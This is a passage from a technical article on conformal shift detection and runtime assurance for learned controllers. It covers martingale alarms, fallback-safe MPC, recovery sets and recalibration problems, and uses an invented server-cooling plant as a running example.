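Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict quality ratings of white wines, calibrated them on another 1,000 white wines, then switched to red. With a random forest and an alarm at 100, the median delay was 70 wines when the score was the actual rating minus the predicted one, and 222 when the score ignored the sign of the error. The invented plant's score is the size of the largest gap, so it also ignores the sign. That makes sense for a flag, but a signed error would probably be better for testing whether the hall has started to run warmer than forecast.

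A classifier can also learn what has changed. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to predict which of two cases, one from the new data and one held back from the old, is more recent. If the old and new data are exchangeable, the network is right half the time, however good it is. A correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so reaching an alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 guesses.

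The recency test was evaluated on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway. As daylight faded, the neural network that estimated the aircraft's position became unreliable enough for it to leave the runway. The recency test raised an alarm after an average of 14.5 evening runs, close to the minimum of 13. A conformal martingale based on distances between images took 161 runs and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. Using features from a pretrained network instead reduced this to 37 runs and one miss. In 300 trials without a change, the recency test raised two false alarms, in line with its 1% limit.

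In a hardware experiment, a floating robot used a camera to approach a docking target, and the experimenters covered a little more of the target after each run. The recency test raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot failed at run 30, before either conformal martingale had raised an alarm. This was a single sequence of gradually worsening runs, the situation the recency test was designed for. Luo and colleagues say the test should inform decisions about later runs, not trigger an intervention during a sudden event. With one case a day, the invented plant would wait at least 13 days for an alarm.

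### Readings that resemble their neighbours

Testing every five-minute reading would be faster, but it would make the guarantee against false alarms less plausible. Consecutive readings resemble each other, which can set off an alarm even when nothing has changed. Suppose one day in five is warm enough for all its readings to rank around the top fifth of past readings, with p-values near 0.2. The bet 1.5 − p then multiplies the capital by 1.3 every five minutes. Starting from 1, the capital reaches 100 after 18 readings, or an hour and a half, even though such warm days occur every week.

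Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied this problem using camera images from a simulated car. A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped vehicle, and a learned controller applied the brakes. They point out that a martingale on such a sequence would keep growing even in familiar conditions, so one of their detectors uses only the last 5 to 20 images. The other generates several variations of each image, tests them, and adds up the evidence over time.

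Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 braking episodes, 92 of which had heavier rain than the training data. Both detectors caught all 92, with average delays of 0.6 to 1 second and at most two false alarms in the other 108 episodes. These delays are short enough to be useful during braking. However, they chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay, so Ville's inequality doesn't limit the false alarms. Even a detector with no false alarms in 108 independent episodes could have a true false alarm rate of up to 2.7% per episode, at 95% confidence.

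Daily scores still vary with the seasons, so a test that starts in October may well raise an alarm in the first hot week of summer. The alarm would be correct, but operators would already expect the change. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases in randomly shuffled batches to avoid breaking exchangeability for irrelevant reasons. Shuffling the days within each week would remove the effect of weekday order, but not the effect of a week-long heat wave.

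Few published studies apply these tests to infrastructure. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes fairly close, with a control chart for industrial processes that plots conformal p-values. Staff need to learn only that a point below the red line signals an anomaly. However, the chart tests each point separately, so false alarms accumulate as they do with any repeated check.

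### Harmless changes and changes the test misses

An alarm is evidence that new data are not exchangeable with the calibration data, but it isn't evidence of danger. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a self-driving controller on roads with painted lines meant to mislead it. Their method detected the lines in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two martingales to try to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. One tracks only a model's inputs, such as outdoor temperature and server load, and the other tracks its prediction errors. Once the inputs appear to have changed, the method starts to reweight the old errors to match the new mix of inputs, using the likelihood ratio for covariate shift. At the invented plant, the results might mean the following.

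| Inputs | Reweighted errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | More hot days, but the forecasts are as good as before in hot weather |
| Alarm | Alarm | Weather too different from the past for reweighting to work |
| No alarm | Alarm | The hall itself responds differently, perhaps because of a clogged filter |

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people so that the 90% prediction intervals covered more outcomes than before. This change triggered an unnecessary alarm from an ordinary martingale but not from the weighted one. When they introduced harmful changes in three datasets, both kinds of martingale needed an average of 115 to 192 cases to detect them, compared with 475 to 813 for a method that tracked interval errors directly. Weighting reduced needless alarms without noticeably slowing detection, though at one score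 a day, 115 cases would take almost four months.

The method has to estimate the likelihood ratio, so a poor estimate alone may cause an alarm. Its general theorem requires that each new case depend only on the values of earlier cases, not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a revision, after finding a counterexample to the original theorem. Weather would usually violate it, since tomorrow's temperature depends more on today's than on last month's.

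Some very large changes in the data do not affect the distribution of the p-values. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated two correlated measurements and scored each pair by how probable the second was given the first. The capital grew beyond 10 to the power of 255 when both averages rose by two standard deviations, but it shrank when they rose by 20 and 10 standard deviations. The larger change preserved the relationship between the measurements, so the scores had the same distribution as before.

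The predictions in that example also stayed valid, for the same reason. If the scores of ordinary days keep their old distribution, the plant's threshold still flags about 5% of those days. The miss rate could still rise, because new valves might fail in a way that barely raises the score, and the scores of ordinary days would not show this. Testing the scores of failures could reveal the problem, but at one failure every 200 days, that test would take 25 years.

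### What an operator can do after an alarm

After an alarm at the invented plant, the operators should stop quoting the 5% false alarm rate and look for a cause. They could check the sensors, the maintenance log and any recent changes in server load. They shouldn't assume from the alarm that the hall is about to overheat. The calibration data may also stop applying without an alarm, because Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm but not the probability of missing a change.

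If the cause is permanent, the flag needs new calibration data, and the forecaster may need retraining. Vovk and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when to retrain. They divide the training data into three parts and run three martingales, each with a model trained on two parts and calibrated on the third. They retrain when two of the three reach 100. Each martingale has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03, and the chance of two or more is at most 1.5%. For long-term use, they add CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts alarms. Restarting the test after each retraining adds another chance of a false alarm, so ten restarts of a test with a 1% limit could bring the total chance to 10%.

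The operators also have to decide which days' data to keep for calibration. Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the most recent data until it detects a change. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) develops methods for estimating when the change happened, and explains that standard methods are invalid here because the data determined when the test stopped. Recalibrating on the days just before the alarm is risky for the same reason. High scores on those days helped to trigger the alarm, so using them may set the new threshold too high and make the flag miss more faults.

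A maintenance record that dates the change independently would help. Without one, the cautious choice is to use only days after the alarm. Until the operators have collected the 19 ordinary days needed for a 5% limit, the hall has no flag with a valid guarantee.

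## Switching to a fallback controller

At the invented plant, the PID controllers have to cool the server hall after every flag, and the calculations so far assumed that they always succeed. Suppose they fail on one in five of the days when the flag correctly warns of a failure. At the earlier rates of one failure in 200 days and 5% missed, unflagged failures alone overheat the hall once every 4000 days. With the PID controllers' failures included, the hall overheats about once every 830 days. A flag that missed no failures would only extend that to 1000 days.

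For a reliable flag to make a system safe, three more conditions have to hold:

- The flag goes up while the fallback can still prevent the failure.
- The learned controller never brings the system into a state from which even an immediate handover would fail.
- The fallback works without whatever has broken.

Conformal calibration can quantify the timing of the flag. The other conditions depend on the physics of the system and the design of the fallback, and calibration data for the flag can't establish that they hold.

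### Flagging while the fallback can still help

In a Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the system until a safety violation is imminent, and then a provably safe baseline controller takes over. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues describe finding the recoverable region, the states from which the baseline controller guarantees recovery, as a key step in choosing when to switch.

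A state can be safe for now and still lie outside that region. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which covers learned controllers in radio networks, therefore uses three nested sets. The trigger set, in which the flag stays down, must lie inside the recoverable set, which is itself inside the safe set. A flag that goes up only after the system has left the recoverable set is too late by definition.

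Suppose that after a handover at the invented plant, colder air takes ten minutes to stop the temperature rising. A hall warming by 0.1°C a minute will warm by another 1°C in that time, so the PID controllers must take over at 24°C or below to prevent overheating. At 0.2°C a minute, they must take over at 23°C or below. Because the software checks only every five minutes, the hall can warm for nearly that long before the next check, which lowers these limits to 23.5°C and 22°C.

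The invented plant's flag doesn't account for any of this, because its score is a forecast error. If a cold aisle reaches 24.9°C when the forecast was 23°C, the error of 1.9°C raises the flag, but the hall will probably pass 25°C within about a minute. Calibrating the flag for 30 minutes' notice, as described earlier, would solve this as long as no rescue takes longer than that.

In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) split the proof of a safe handover in a similar way. One part shows that the monitor checks often enough, and the other shows that the fallback brings the risk back down within a set time.

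A late handover can reduce the number of tasks a robot completes. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) disturbed a simulated robot during its tasks and started a recovery procedure either immediately or after a delay. The robot completed 73.3% of tasks without a delay, 65.8% with a delay of 10 steps, and between 58 and 62% with delays of 20 to 40 steps, so most of the drop came from the first 20 steps of delay.

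### Keeping a way out

Even an immediate flag doesn't help if the fallback controller can't keep the system safe from its current state. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give the example of a delivery drone that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. If the network fails, the obvious fallback is to land, but the drone may be above a busy road. The learned controller at the invented plant could create a similar problem by running the hall at 24.8°C to save electricity. If a fault then occurred, the PID controllers would have almost no margin below the temperature limit.

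So the operators have to restrict what the learned controller does even when nothing is wrong. One way is to check every command in advance. The motion planner *SCRAMPPI* (2026) simulates its chosen command for one step and checks that recovery would still be possible from the resulting state. If not, it tries a second command, and if that fails too, it reports the problem to the software that decides when to switch. Once a recovery begins, its time limit doesn't restart at each update, so the controller can't keep postponing the end of the manoeuvre.

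The fallback may also need stronger actuators than the policy it replaces. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires this, on the grounds that a fallback with no more authority than the policy can't undo what the policy did. The operators of the invented plant could meet this requirement by limiting the learned controller to eight of the ten cooling units and keeping two in reserve.

### Recovery sets

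Sinha and colleagues make "somewhere safe to go" precise with what they call a recovery set. This is a set R of safe states, together with a recovery policy π, such that the policy keeps the system in R whatever happens. In symbols,

f(x, π(y), w) is in R for every state x in R and every possible disturbance w,

where f gives the next state and y is whatever the sensors still measure correctly after the fault. The policy may use y and nothing else. A drone that has landed in a field and switched off its rotors is in a recovery set, because it can stay there without seeing anything.

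This definition requires the fallback to work without the broken part. The PID controllers at the invented plant meet this condition only for some faults. They meet it when the neural network makes a bad decision, because they run without the network. If a valve sticks, they still have to use that valve, though the other nine units may compensate. If a temperature sensor reads 2°C too low, they act on the same wrong reading as the network did.

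*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) gives a condition under which a robot's recovery succeeds despite disturbances. Suppose recovery shrinks the robot's distance L from the planned motion at a rate of at least γL, while disturbances and modelling errors increase it at a rate of at most d. Recovery then works from a distance r if γr is greater than d, and in the long run L settles at d/γ or less.

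The same arithmetic gives a recovery set for the invented plant. Suppose the PID controllers, once they take effect, remove a tenth of any excess above 23°C every minute, and server load and weather add at most 0.1°C a minute. The excess then settles at 1°C or less, so a hall at or below 24°C stays there. If a heat wave raises the disturbance to 0.2°C a minute, the excess can reach 2°C, which is the 25°C limit, so a recovery set that operators calculated in winter may not be valid in July.

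### How Fallback-Safe MPC works

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first command, then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC adds an escape plan. A neural network estimates the system's state from camera images, and the engineers choose in advance how large an error in this estimate the controller should tolerate. Any larger error counts as a perception fault. At each step, the software does the following.

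1. It reads the network's estimate, the measurements that don't depend on the network, and a score for how unusual the image looks.
2. If the flag is down, it plans two sequences of commands. One pursues the task. The other uses only the independent measurements and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without breaking a safety limit, for every possible disturbance and every tolerable error.
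3. It requires both sequences to begin with the same command, and carries out that command.
4. If the flag goes up, it follows the escape plan from the previous step, then applies the recovery policy from then on.

Because the first command is shared, the system is always one step into a valid escape plan. If a fault appears at the next step, the rest of that plan still works, and the bad estimate can't have corrupted it because the software made the plan before the fault. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes an earlier scheme that also stores a recovery sequence at each step and uses it if the main controller stops providing one.

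The software can't run out of escape plans while the estimates are good enough. If it had a valid plan at the previous step, it can drop the first command, which it has already carried out, and add one step of the recovery policy at the end. The new plan is valid because the recovery policy never leaves the recovery set. By induction, a valid plan at the start guarantees one at every step until the flag is raised, provided that this happens no later than the first fault.

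Two simulations with a simplified drone show why the planning matters. In the first, the drone's vision failed during a landing. Fallback-Safe MPC flew it back up into open space, while a standard controller that relied on the faulty vision crashed. In the second, the drone had to cross above a road on which it must not land. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed the drone before the road until it had found an escape plan that reached the far side, then crossed. A competing controller planned an escape only after the fault, and the drone came down on the road. Sinha and colleagues gave the drone a perfect fault detector in both simulations, so they tested only the fallback.

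### Calibrating the flag at the first fault

To replace the perfect detector, they adapt the miss-rate calibration of Luo and colleagues. The escape plan works if the flag is raised at or before the first fault, so only the score at the first fault matters. This avoids the usual problem of repeated, correlated checks when a score is computed at every step. The calibration data are therefore M scores, each taken at the first fault in a different run, and runs without a fault contribute no score.

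For a target miss rate ε, the result is

P(no flag by the first fault | a fault occurs) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1) + d_TV.

The extra 1/(M + 1) again comes from rounding. The last term is the total variation distance between two distributions of the state, the estimate and the score at the first fault: one for the calibration runs, and one for runs in use that reach a fault without an earlier flag. Since the escape plan works whenever the flag is in time, the same three terms limit the risk for the whole system:

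P(the run stays safe throughout) ≥ 1 − ε − 1/(M + 1) − d_TV.

This is a cautious bound, because it treats every run as if it had a fault.

The shift term has no useful bound without further assumptions. Sinha and colleagues remove it by collecting the calibration runs with the same planner and mix of conditions as in deployment, under a supervisor that knows the true state and takes over at the first fault. A deployed run then proceeds exactly like a supervised one until the flag is raised or a fault occurs. Every missed fault in deployment therefore corresponds to a supervised run whose score at the first fault was below the threshold, and the ranking argument bounds how often that happens.

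The calibration could probably be less cautious without weakening the bound. A flag that checks every step also catches a run whose score peaked shortly before the fault and then fell. Calibrating on the highest score up to the first fault, instead of the score at the fault, would give a threshold at least as high, and a higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms.

### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the full system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, where it had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They trained it on 40,000 labelled images, all from clear mornings, then used it in conditions that included rain, snow and darkness. In 20 example runs, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

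The fallback was to brake to a stop, which needs no camera. An error of more than 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading counted as a perception fault. The flag used a score from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images and does badly on unfamiliar ones. The flag was calibrated on 100 supervised runs and tested on 900 more.

The miss rate stayed within its bound at every risk level. The false alarm rate has no theoretical bound, but it was close to zero at risk levels of 5% and above. At a risk level of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the flagged runs would have ended off the runway without the switch to the fallback controller.

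The remaining runs, up to a fifth of those flagged, would have been fine. Most of them don't count as false alarms, because the false alarm rate here covers only runs with no perception fault. An error of 1.5 metres is a fault, but it won't necessarily take an aircraft off a runway with 6 metres to spare. An operator who pays for every stop may find the share of unnecessary stops more useful than the false alarm rate.

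Calibration and test runs came from the same random mix of weather, so the shift term was zero by design. The test shows that 100 runs can make an old network safe to use in new conditions that engineers have sampled, but not how the flag would perform in fog if none of the 100 runs included it.

### What a cooling plant could copy

Fallback-Safe MPC needs a model of the system and firm limits on the disturbances. Such models exist for aircraft on runways, but server rooms are much harder to model, so it would be hard to prove that an escape plan always exists for a plant like the invented one. Calibrating the flag needs no assumptions about the distribution, but the rest of the proof needs a good deal of engineering knowledge.

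The operators can instead test the handover. If 59 independent handovers all succeed, the operators can be 95% confident that the fallback fails in at most 5% of such cases. Each false alarm already serves as a test, but at roughly 18 false alarms a year, 59 tests would take more than three years. With one planned drill a week, they would take just over a year.

A real handover may start with the hall at 24°C and a valve stuck, conditions that a drill on an ordinary day doesn't test. The operators should therefore start some drills from a warm hall with one unit switched off. If the drills are realistic, the two error rates can be added, so a flag that misses 5% of failures and a fallback that fails in 5% of handovers leave at most 10% of failures unprevented.

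### Learning where recovery is possible

When engineers can simulate a system but can't compute its recoverable set exactly, they can train a neural network to approximate it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability defines V(x) as the smallest safety margin the system will ever have, starting from state x, under the best possible control. If V(x) is positive, some policy can keep the system safe. Reinforcement learning can estimate both V and the policy, but either estimate may be wrong.

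Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use split conformal prediction to correct for errors in V. They took one random state from each of 10,000 simulated runs, ran the learned backup policy from that state, and recorded the safety value it achieved. The score is how much the network overestimated that value. They subtract the calibrated quantile of these scores from the predicted value of the next state, and the backup takes over whenever the result is zero or less.

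This guarantees that the corrected value is a true lower bound for one new state with the chosen probability. The guarantee doesn't cover all the states in a run at once or make the backup safe. Tabbara and colleagues describe the backup only as the best policy available. They trained five versions and tested each in 50 simulated attempts to overtake on a highway, at an error level of 6%.

| Controller | Correction | Collided or left the road |
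|---|---|---|
| No backup | – | 46% |
| Version 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Version 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Version 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Version 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Version 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| All five combined | – | 4% |

A difference of two percentage points is only one trial, but the version with the largest correction had by far the most violations of the five, even though a larger correction makes the backup take over earlier and should therefore be safer. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early switching put the backup into states it had rarely met in training. A large correction is also a sign of an inaccurate value function, whose backup policy may be poor as well. Switching earlier can do harm when the backup has not been trained for the situation.

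Their second stage avoids the problem by testing the complete system with the switching rule already fixed. If k of N new runs fail, they state that the probability of staying safe follows Beta(N − k, k + 1). The proof chooses its error level after counting the failures, which the conformal theorem doesn't allow. The lower end of this distribution is still valid because it matches the standard exact confidence limit for a proportion. With 2 failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence.

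Testing the whole system covers the flag, the timing and the fallback together, so the operator doesn't need to check each condition separately, but it takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the invented hall overheats at most once in 4000 days, its operators would need about 12,000 days (33 years) without overheating.

### Rules with long-run guarantees

Some switching rules adjust their thresholds during operation, using forms of the adaptive update rule described earlier. Their guarantees apply to averages over time, and the quantity averaged differs between rules.

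*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to a learned safety value. After each step, its method, ACoFi, compares the value the network predicted for an action with the value the network computes from the next observation. If the predictions are too optimistic, ACoFi switches to the backup policy sooner. In the long run, the main controller's actions lead to a learned value below the chosen limit in at most a fraction α of steps.

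Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often the network contradicts its own earlier estimate, so a network that is consistently wrong could satisfy it. They also state that ACoFi doesn't certify the backup.

The guarantee explains little of the results. In one simulation, a car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, with α set to 20%. Even without a backup, the learned value fell below the limit in only about 3% of steps, already well within 20%. ACoFi still reduced these steps from 15–20 per run to between 0 and 2.4, compared with 1.2 to 4.8 for a fixed threshold. In a harder simulation with 1000 steps per run, the number of such steps fell from 287 without a backup to 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at its strictest setting. But the car also reached its goal far less often, 1.2 times per run with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with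 ACoFi, compared with 5.9 without a backup.

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) switch controllers based on a forecast. In a simulated highway, a network predicts how close the nearest car will soon be, and conformal PID control tracks the prediction's margin of error. A cautious policy takes over from a fast one when the predicted danger plus the margin passes a threshold that the user sets by hand. They also trained a third policy that took the prediction and the margin as inputs and could learn how to use them. All the training took place at 20 to 30 metres per second, and each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds.

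| Allowed speed (m/s) | Fast policy alone | Switching rule | Policy trained on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s |
| 20–40 | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s |
| 20–50 | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s |

The switching rule kept the car on the road much longer, mostly by slowing it down. The trained policy made poor use of the margin, probably because the margin was always small during training and the policy never learned what to do when it grew. Huang and colleagues also used the rule to slow down a four-legged robot when its camera-based position tracking was about to fail. The robot followed its path more accurately but usually took longer.

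Their theorem limits the long-run share of wrong forecasts, so it doesn't limit collisions directly. For the policies that switch, it relies on the same kind of "eventually safe" assumption as conformal decision theory, and it needs prompt feedback on each forecast.

#### Weighing errors by the harm they do

The adaptive rule reacts equally to a near miss and a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, change the update to

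αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Lₜ), with Lₜ = errₜ(1 + βcₜ),

where c is the harm done by breaking a safety limit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much harm counts. With a 1% target and β = 4, an error that does no harm lowers the level by 0.99γ, and one with a harm of 0.5 lowers it by 2.99γ. The margin therefore widens about three times as much.

Their controller picks the best command whose predicted safety margin is at least as large as the current margin of error, instead of handing over to a separate fallback. As long as such a command exists, the system can break a safety limit only if the prediction was wrong by more than the margin of error, so every violation counts as an error. The long-run average of L is at most α, which limits both the frequency of violations and their average harm. Since harm never exceeds 1, the average harm is at most α/(1 + β), or 0.2% of the maximum in this example.

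The rule again requires a way out, which here means that a suitable command exists. After several harmful errors, the margin grows to the largest possible forecast error. If that is 5°C at the invented plant, the controller must find a command that keeps the predicted temperature at or below 20°C, and there may be no such command on a hot day. The rule also adjusts for severe harm only after the controller has caused some.

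### Waiting while a controller adapts

Switching too readily can do harm when the controller could have handled the fault itself. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, trained a spacecraft controller that infers which actuator has failed and compensates. In simulation, it recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. A safety shield that switches to a holding mode and stays there can prevent such recoveries, because the spacecraft looks out of control while the controller is still adapting.

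Shojaei's solution uses split conformal prediction to set a recovery deadline, which the shield takes into account before it engages. The learned controller stayed in control 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught cases where the controller failed to recover.

An operator could calibrate a deadline for recovery from past recovery times. With 99 successful recoveries and a 5% error level, the deadline would be the 95th shortest time, and the fallback would interrupt at most 5% of the recoveries that would have succeeded. This limits needless handovers, but the deadline must also be short enough that the fallback can still help when it takes over. In a hall that warms by 0.1°C a minute, a ten-minute wait leaves the fallback with 1°C less margin.

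The deadline also depends on the kinds of fault in the calibration data. A retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered only 57 to 67% of the time from faults outside its training range. Waiting for the controller to recover from such a fault is much less likely to work, and the operator may not know that the fault is of an unfamiliar kind.

### A person as the fallback

Many systems hand over to a person. In the work of Feldman and colleagues, the flag is a signal for a test pilot to break off a manoeuvre. Its required lead time is a quarter of a second, about as long as a person needs to react to an expected signal, so the pilot has little time left to act. Under the theorem, a warning counts as successful whether or not the pilot recovers the aircraft.

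*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which applies the idea to robots that plan with a language model. An instruction such as "put the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there are two bowls on the table. The language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of actions that contains a correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

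The robot acts alone and makes the wrong choice only if the set contains a single wrong action, so this happens in at most a share ε of cases. The calibration doesn't limit how often the robot asks, and a poor language model will ask more often. The promise that the robot will choose correctly also assumes that the person always does. More generally,

P(right choice) ≥ 1 − ε − P(the robot asks and the person chooses wrongly).

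At an error level of 5%, the guaranteed success rate falls from 95% to 91% if the robot asks a person for help in 40% of cases and the person is wrong in a tenth of those.

Choosing between two bowls is easy, and the robot can wait for the answer. A technician who has to keep a server hall from overheating at 03:00 has a harder task and a time limit. If the technician needs 40 minutes to arrive and the hall overheats in 30, help will come too late however accurate the flag is. An automatic fallback that holds the temperature until the technician arrives would remove the deadline and let the technician concentrate on finding the fault.

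### Switching back after a fault

Fallback-Safe MPC never returns control to the neural network after a flag, and Sinha and colleagues leave that step to future work. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* also keeps the backup controller running permanently after a switch. An aircraft that has braked on a runway can wait for help, but a cooling plant that permanently stopped using its learned controller after the first false alarm would lose its savings within weeks.

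The filters of Tabbara and colleagues and of Huriot and colleagues instead choose between the controllers again at every step. They return control to the main controller as soon as the learned value looks safe, and it may then start to cause the same problem again. Frequent switching can destabilise a system even if each controller is stable alone, because every switch causes a disturbance that needs time to die down. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026), which covers learned and fallback controllers for linear systems, therefore computes a minimum time to wait between switches.

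The invented plant returns control to the learned controller at midnight, whatever caused the flag. If a valve sticks on Monday and isn't repaired until Thursday, the learned controller could overheat the hall on three separate days. A flag that catches 95% of failures independently each day would catch all three only 86% of the time. The 5% miss rate is per day, so the chance of missing at least one failure from the same fault rises each time the learned controller resumes control before the repair.

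A better rule would keep the PID controllers in charge until someone has found the cause or ruled out a fault. The operators could also require the forecast errors to stay low for a day before they switch back, but errors under the PID controllers may be weak evidence of how the hall will respond to the learned controller. A cautious operator would switch back on the morning of a mild day, with a technician on site and the temperature well below 24°C, so that the PID controllers have a wide margin if the learned controller is flagged again.

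## When the controller and its flag change the data

If an operator returns control to the learned controller only on mild mornings, the next calibration set will contain almost only mild days. This is policy-induced shift, a distribution shift caused by the actions of the controller or its fallback. It can break exchangeability even if the weather, the servers and the equipment never change.

Retraining is the clearest example. Suppose engineers retrain the invented plant's controller to save more electricity, and the new version runs the fans slower and keeps the hall at 24°C instead of 23°C. If slower fans make the air temperature harder to forecast, scores might exceed the 1.8°C threshold on 15% of ordinary days instead of 5%. The general bound on lost coverage still applies, but nobody can measure the distance between the old and new scores until the new controller has run.

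Raising a flag doesn't in itself invalidate that day's bound, because until the score crosses the threshold, the day runs as it would have with no flag installed. This is why Fallback-Safe MPC can keep its guarantee by calibrating under the deployed controller. The problem comes from the data collected on flagged days.

### How the threshold tightens itself

The invented plant calibrates only on days that the learned controller finished without overheating. Once the flag is in use, no day with a score above 1.8°C can qualify. If the operators recalibrate on the new days by the same rule, the new threshold will flag 5% of the days that the old one let through. Only 0.95 × 0.95 of ordinary days, about 90%, now pass without a flag. With the m-th threshold set this way,

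average share of ordinary days flagged = 1 − 0.95^m.

This is 23% for the fifth threshold, 40% for the tenth and more than half for the fourteenth. Each calibration is correct for the days it uses, and the hall has not changed.

This can also affect the learned controller itself. If the PID controllers run the hall on every difficult afternoon, the records contain no recent example of the learned controller handling one. A new version trained on those records may do worse on such afternoons, which would justify even more caution.

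Operators can stop the threshold from falling by keeping flagged days in the calibration data. A day that reached 1.9°C before the handover would have ended with a score of at least 1.9°C, so it still counts as a day above the threshold. But if the forecasts get worse and 12% of days raise the flag, the correct threshold is above 1.8°C, and operators can't tell how far above from days cut short by the handover. Some of those days would have ended in overheating, so they don't belong among the ordinary days.

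### Outcomes that nobody observes

After a handover, nobody sees whether the learned controller would have failed. Statisticians call such an outcome censored. The earlier example of 4000 days, with a flag that catches 95% of failures and goes up on 5% of ordinary days, looks like this:

| | Would have overheated | Would have been fine |
|---|---|---|
| Flag stays down | 1 day, observed | 3781 days, observed |
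| Flag goes up | 19 days, outcome hidden | 199 days, outcome hidden |

The operators know only that the flag went up 218 times and missed one failure. They can't tell from the plant's records how many of the flags were false alarms. If all 218 were, the false alarm rate would be 5.5% and the miss rate 100%. If none were, the false alarm rate would be zero and the miss rate 0.5%.

They also provide fewer failures to learn from. At one unflagged failure every 4000 days, collecting 19 new ones would take 208 years, and all of them would have scores too low to raise the flag. A threshold calibrated on these alone would raise the flag far too often.

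An adaptive rule for the miss rate loses half of its error signal if the misses are visible but the catches that should offset them are not. The threshold then moves in one direction until the flag is permanently raised.

Most online methods need to see every outcome, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) presents an exception, for problems where the true answer becomes known only if it lies in the prediction set. For example, someone searching for a document can confirm the right one only if it appears among the results. The invented plant's feedback is similarly one-sided, but the method is for independent cases from one distribution, which a changing controller doesn't produce.

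### Ways to find out what would have happened

#### Simulation

A simulator can run the same situation twice, with and without the handover. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this for two robot policies. The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and simulator every few steps, restored it, and let the policy continue either directly or after a scripted recovery. This produced 128,340 alternative endings to 1,562 attempts.

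In one setting, only 14 of the 66 failed attempts contained a moment from which the policy had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding by itself. When the scripted recovery was also allowed, the number rose to 34. In other settings the recovery made matters worse, so even a correct alarm could lead to a harmful intervention.

They also calculated when an alarm is worth acting on. If the response is to stop and start again, even a detector that recognises every failure immediately needs a false alarm rate of no more than 2.0 to 3.3%, because above that needless restarts waste more time than the detector saves. These failures only wasted time, however, and a higher rate is acceptable where a failure does more harm, as at the invented plant.

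All of this depends on faithful replay. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues check that a restored run, with random disturbances switched off, reproduces the original exactly. A plant operator can't return a server hall to yesterday's state, and a simulator with slightly wrong airflow could give the wrong answer on the days that matter.

#### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, software computes its output but doesn't act on it. If the flag runs this way, the learned controller keeps running the plant, so every outcome can be observed, but the flag offers no protection. The invented plant would overheat about once in the time it takes to collect 199 ordinary days this way.

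The operators could instead leave the PID controllers in charge after a flag and record what the learned controller would have done. This is safe, and a plainly absurd command would stand out. But the temperatures that follow result from the PID controllers' commands, so small errors that would have built up over an hour under the learned controller do not accumulate.

#### Occasional non-intervention

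The most direct remedy is to ignore a random share of flags. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, show how to update a threshold from outcomes that are visible only some of the time. If the chance of seeing the outcome at step t is pₜ, the update is

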